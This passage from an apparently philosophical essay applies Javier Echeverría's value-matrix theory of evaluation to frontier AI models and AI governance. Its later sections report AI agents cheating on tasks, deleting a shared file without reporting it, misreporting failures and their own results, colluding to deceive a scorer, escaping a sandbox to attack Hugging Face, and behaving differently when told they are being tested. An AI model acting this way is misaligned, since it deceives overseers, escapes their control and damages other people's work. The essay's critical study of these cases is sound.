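López Ganem (2018), in *Dialéctica de la imbricación entre tecnociencia y ciencia económica*, a master's thesis at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, makes a different charge of relativism. He argues that Echeverría leaves the importance of each family of values to the context, and so fails to explain why economic values tend to absorb the rest. López Ganem is right that Echeverría doesn't explain how economic values came to dominate, although Echeverría does not treat the families as equals, since he always places economic values in the core. Economic values can absorb the others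 even inside a matrix. If an evaluator scores ecological damage by the cost of cleaning it up, the table still has an ecological column, but that column now holds economic values, with a price in place of a limit on damage.

### Mariconda's objection

Mariconda, a philosopher at the University of São Paulo, rejects the whole approach in *Get ready for technoscience* (2012), a review of the 2003 book. He thinks that Echeverría is more interested in promoting evaluation than in understanding technoscience, and turns philosophy into an uncritical technique for managers and science policy. He objects that the theory's agents are stereotypes, such as a scientist with only scientific values and a lawyer with only legal ones, whereas real people have confused mixtures of values. Real people also work in hierarchies, which the theory ignores when it treats them as individuals deliberating freely.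 Finally, the theory has evaluators apply values to actions from outside, whereas Mariconda holds that habits and institutional rules already contain values before anyone deliberates.

Some of these criticisms are mistaken. Mariconda says that Echeverría allows only a positive or a negative value for each action, but degrees of satisfaction are central to the matrix. As for values coming from outside, Echeverría had already said in the dialogue with Queraltó that values arise in practices and relations, and people pass them on by imitation and education until whole groups share them. The complaint about stereotypes applies to much of the book, where each member of the plural agent stands for one family of values, although the notation allows a scientist to score a project on its dignity or its cost.

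The objection about hierarchy is the most serious. The expression v_ijk(A_i) does not show whether one evaluator can fire another, and an engineer who scores her employer's project is in a different position from an outside inspector. Meta-evaluation is the obvious way to address this, since Echeverría lists pressure on committees among the things to examine, but it would work only if the meta-evaluators did not answer to the same employer.

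The 2003 book's best answer to the charge that evaluation is merely a managerial technique is that matrices expose missing criteria. A critic can compare two evaluators' tables and see what each leaves out. Echeverría's example is the official indicators for science and technology, which covered spending, staff, publications, patents and innovation, with social indicators a recent addition. None were ecological, legal or ethical, and he regards this as a defect in the evaluations that used them. He asks critics to name the value they want to include and the weights they would change, which turns a general complaint about ideology into a specific proposal. Mariconda gives this critical use of the method too little credit. But adding a column does not by itself change a verdict. If the committee in the invented example had left out ecological damage, and a critic persuaded it to add damage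 as a peripheral disvalue, project A would still pass.

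## Applying the framework to AI systems and their governance

Echeverría had begun studying the social space that electronic networks create before the 2003 book, and his remarks about AI belong to that work. In *Los señores del aire* ("The Lords of the Air", 1999) he called this space the third environment. The first is the natural environment and the second is the urban one, with its markets, states and churches. In both, people mostly have to be near each other to act on each other. In the third, they act at a distance through networks and depend on equipment and services that somebody else owns. The lords of the title are the companies that build and run these networks, whose power Echeverría compared with that of feudal lords.

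### Technopersons and technoserfs

In *Tecnopersonas* (2020), Echeverría and Lola S. Almendros, a philosopher at the CSIC's Institute of Philosophy, examine how this environment affects the people in it. They distinguish three kinds of technoperson. The first includes people and organisations insofar as they act through computers, along with living things that have been patented and computerised. The second includes robots and software, and the third includes digitised characters, real or fictional. Ordinary users become technopersons gradually. They accept the terms of a service, the service records what they do, and the records add up to an identity in databases that most users could not understand. An article on adolescents in *Telos* (2025) raises the question of which side of life our applications, platforms and devices still leave out, and describes people as comfortable but disoriented.

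By August 2026 Echeverría was putting the feudal comparison more bluntly. In Montevideo for an event on AI at the University of the Republic, he told the newspaper *la diaria* that users are vassals or serfs of the big technology firms, "technovassals" and "technoserfs" (Barrios 2026, *“Somos tecnosiervos” y “en el espacio electrónico no hay libertad”*). He said electronic space is a system of domination without freedom that now rules over major strategic decisions and war.

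The comparison is apt in one respect, because users supply data under terms of service they had no part in writing, much as serfs worked the land on the lord's terms. Users do not set the thresholds either. But they can leave a service, even if they lose contacts and records when they do. By the standard of Echeverría's own 2003 book, "there is no freedom" is also too general, because it does not specify which kind of freedom users lack. The complaint is more useful when divided into specific freedoms, such as whether users can take their data to a rival or stop a company from training a model on it. A regulator could set a minimum for each.

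### Comparing two models

The comparison below applies Echeverría's acceptance rule to two leading AI models of late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, using one value and one disvalue that outside testers have measured. Echeverría did not make this comparison himself.

Quality of work is the value by which the research group Epoch AI judges models when it gives them tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines a model's score as the share of items it satisfies on the list Epoch would use to judge an employee. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. In October the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent. Hong (2026) later tested their successors and four other models in *How good are Fable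 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee.

The disvalue here is cheating. Gray Swan, a security startup, publishes the results of its safety tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), which gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable cheated in 4.1 per cent. In one test, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it. Anyone who looked only at the result would have called that run a success. The damage falls under consequences, which Echeverría lists as a separate component.

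In the table, Epoch's standard is a core requirement only where the model would replace an employee. In the other cases, failing to meet it only raises a doubt, because the work is simpler or a person checks it. The limits on cheating are invented.

| Use of the model | Epoch's standard | Most cheating | Astra | Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing an Epoch employee | core | 5% | fails | fails |
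| First drafts that a person checks | peripheral | 5% | passes | passes |
| Routine work on shared files | peripheral | 1% | passes | fails |

Astra does at least as well as Fable in every row, but when both models miss a standard, we cannot tell from that result which does better work. Fable is good enough for drafts but not for shared files, so a buyer has to say what the model is for before anyone can judge it. This agrees with Echeverría's view that we should judge actions rather than devices. Epoch also judges models by task. It dropped a simple chart-making task from its tests because the earlier Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step, although the same model failed on its other work.

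Epoch's percentages may do little more than rank results, although they look like a metric scale. Hong and colleagues warn that 65 per cent does not mean 65 per cent of the way to automation, since the models may be satisfying the easier items.

An average also hides which part of the work went wrong. In Epoch's October round, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low. As a result, 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A matrix would record the badly set limit and the false finding as separate faults, so whoever had to fix the experiment would know where to start.

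### How far to trust the scores

The samples are small. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October round had 11 tasks. Gray Swan's cheating test has 25 scenarios, and Faisal's description of five repetitions suggests about 125 runs per model, so the difference between Astra and Fable may be only four or five runs. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same 4.1 per cent as Fable, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. If Fable's interval is similar, nobody can be sure that it meets a limit of 5 per cent. Echeverría's rule compares a single score with a limit, so it does not cover this situation. An evaluator could require the whole interval to lie below the limit, in which case Fable would probably fail all three rows. The committee should decide how cautious to be and declare this in advance, like any other criterion.

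A low cheating score in a test may also not carry over to ordinary use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment, described as very tentative, that put Fable 5.2 into an environment designed to tempt it into a shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With Fable 5.1 the same line made almost no difference (57 per cent without it and 53 with it). In matrix terms, a test and ordinary use are different contexts, and a score from one cannot simply stand in for a score from the other.

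Echeverría's demand for openness is hard to meet here because Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of the models' training data. Private test items are compatible with openness if the tester publishes the criteria and the limits and hides only the questions, as examination boards do. Outsiders then have to trust the tester more, which is a good reason for meta-evaluation. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

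Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks and call Fable smart but expensive. They picked the fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and trading, and deliberately left out government and real estate, so an economic judgement about what to test shaped the ranking.

Several families of values have figures. Epoch's tasks test epistemic and technical values, and some aesthetic ones, since Fable 5.1 lost marks for a cluttered graph where Epoch's designer had made a clean one. For economic values, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Fable's price as 8 dollars per million tokens (small units of text) read and 40 dollars per million written. Gray Swan's nine risk areas include bias, data protection, manipulation, and chemical and biological weapons, which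 belong with the social, legal, moral and basic values. None of the nine concerns energy, water or waste, so these tests give no figures for ecological values. Political values have almost no figures either, and testing models one at a time may be the wrong way to get them, because whether AI concentrates power depends more on who owns the models and on what terms than on how a model behaves in a test.

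### The AI Act as a set of thresholds

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets some limits of the kind Echeverría has in mind. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned certain uses of AI, including some forms of social scoring and systems that infer the emotions of employees or pupils. These uses fail on a core criterion, so accuracy or profit cannot make them acceptable.

Several of the bans in the EU's AI Act have conditions or exceptions. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, and the police may use live facial recognition in public for a few listed purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack. In each exception, one value, such as health or survival, changes the limit set for another. Each of Echeverría's thresholds,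 by contrast, applies to a single value, regardless of how the action scores on the others. His defenders could reply that watching a tired driver's face for safety is a different action, with a different objective, from watching an employee's face for signs of discontent. That is reasonable in this case, but if evaluators can redescribe every exception as a new action, the strictness of a threshold depends on how they choose to describe the action.

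By contrast, Article 27 requires the scores but sets no limit. Public bodies, and some private ones such as banks that use AI to judge creditworthiness, must assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use many high-risk systems. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, whom it may affect, the risks, the human supervision and what they will do if harm occurs. This is close to Echeverría's list of components. They must then notify the authorities of the results. The article does not require them to stop if the risks are high, although other laws may. The Act originally scheduled this duty for August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the rules on high-risk systems.

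The Act also treats rights and safety as core values, since a system can be stopped for threatening them. Ecological harm is mostly not grounds for stopping a system, because Article 95 leaves environmental sustainability to voluntary codes of conduct, although the makers of general-purpose models must document the models' energy use. The Act does not cover military systems, so armies still evaluate those with their own matrices.

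### Voters and data centres

American voters may have given ecological and social concerns more weight than the Act does. On 3 November 2026 they voted on local measures to restrict data centres, the computing sites that run AI models. Linford (2026) reported the next day, in *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta*, that data centres had lost ground. Residents might object to a data centre's water use, its effect on the air or the cost of electricity.

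Echeverría placed ecological values mostly at the periphery, where they could be grounds for doubting a project but not for stopping it. If voters stop a data centre because of its water use, ecological values have moved into the core, at least in that town.

A vote against a data centre may reflect economic rather than environmental values. A household that fears a higher utility bill, for example, is applying an economic value from its own perspective. We cannot tell from a yes-or-no ballot which limit the project failed to meet. Residents' values may also not have changed. Those who would always have objected may have gained a place among the evaluators, with the power to refuse.

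Towns' responses to revised projects would help to decide between these explanations. If a town accepts a project after the developer adds its own power supply and a plan to reuse water, then bills and water were probably the real obstacles. If the town still refuses, it has another reason, perhaps distrust of the companies.

The voters' power is also narrow, because they judged only one instrument of AI in one place. A company that loses a vote in one county can build in the next, and the same models will run there.

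### Is an AI agent an agent or an instrument?

Echeverría lists agents and instruments as separate components. An AI agent, a program that plans and takes its own steps towards a goal, could be classed as either.

Faisal describes a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in a cybersecurity test. They were supposed to stay isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents in the test also escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

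If the programs were instruments, this was a fault in OpenAI's tools, and the people to judge are those who built and ran them, whom a court can hold responsible. But the rows for intentions and objectives then contain only OpenAI's, and OpenAI's plan for the test did not include searching for ways to fool the scorer. If the programs were agents, an evaluator can enter their intentions and objectives in those rows and assess their honesty as well as their reliability, but the company can then blame the programs.

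Something can behave differently in a test without being an agent. Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when their software detected an official test, but nobody attributed intentions to the cars, because engineers had written the software to do this. Fable's response to the line about a benchmark more likely came from training than from anyone's design, so the instrument row fits Fable less well than it fits the cars.

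Echeverría's later work leaves more room for nonhuman agents than his 2003 account, but it does not settle whether AI systems can be agents. *Tecnopersonas* counts robots and software as technopersons, but it also counts digitised fictional characters. These do nothing by themselves, so a technoperson is not necessarily an agent. *Javier Echeverría's Perspective* (2023), a review of his work, finds in it a conception of innovation that does not require human participation. In his 2024 article on animal techniques, Echeverría criticises the human-centred bias of the philosophy of technology. If animals can act to satisfy vital values, an agent need not be human, but its actions must serve values. An animal looking for food clearly meets this condition. It is less clear that an AI agent does, because it has no need to eat or reproduce and its goals may be only the ones its training gave it.

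An evaluator can draw up two matrices, although Echeverría does not propose this. The first covers the company's action of running the system, with the AI among the instruments. The second covers what the AI did, with the AI as the agent and its passwords, programs and message boards as the instruments. The evaluator then enters the results of the second matrix in the first as consequences, so the company still answers for them. The evaluator has to avoid counting the same attack twice, once as the failure of an unreliable tool and once as the act of a dishonest agent.

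Listing an AI in the agent row does not make it an evaluator. In some of the runs that peralice examined, Fable misdescribed its own solutions, giving numbers that did not match its code. A model that does this should not decide whether its own work meets the threshold.
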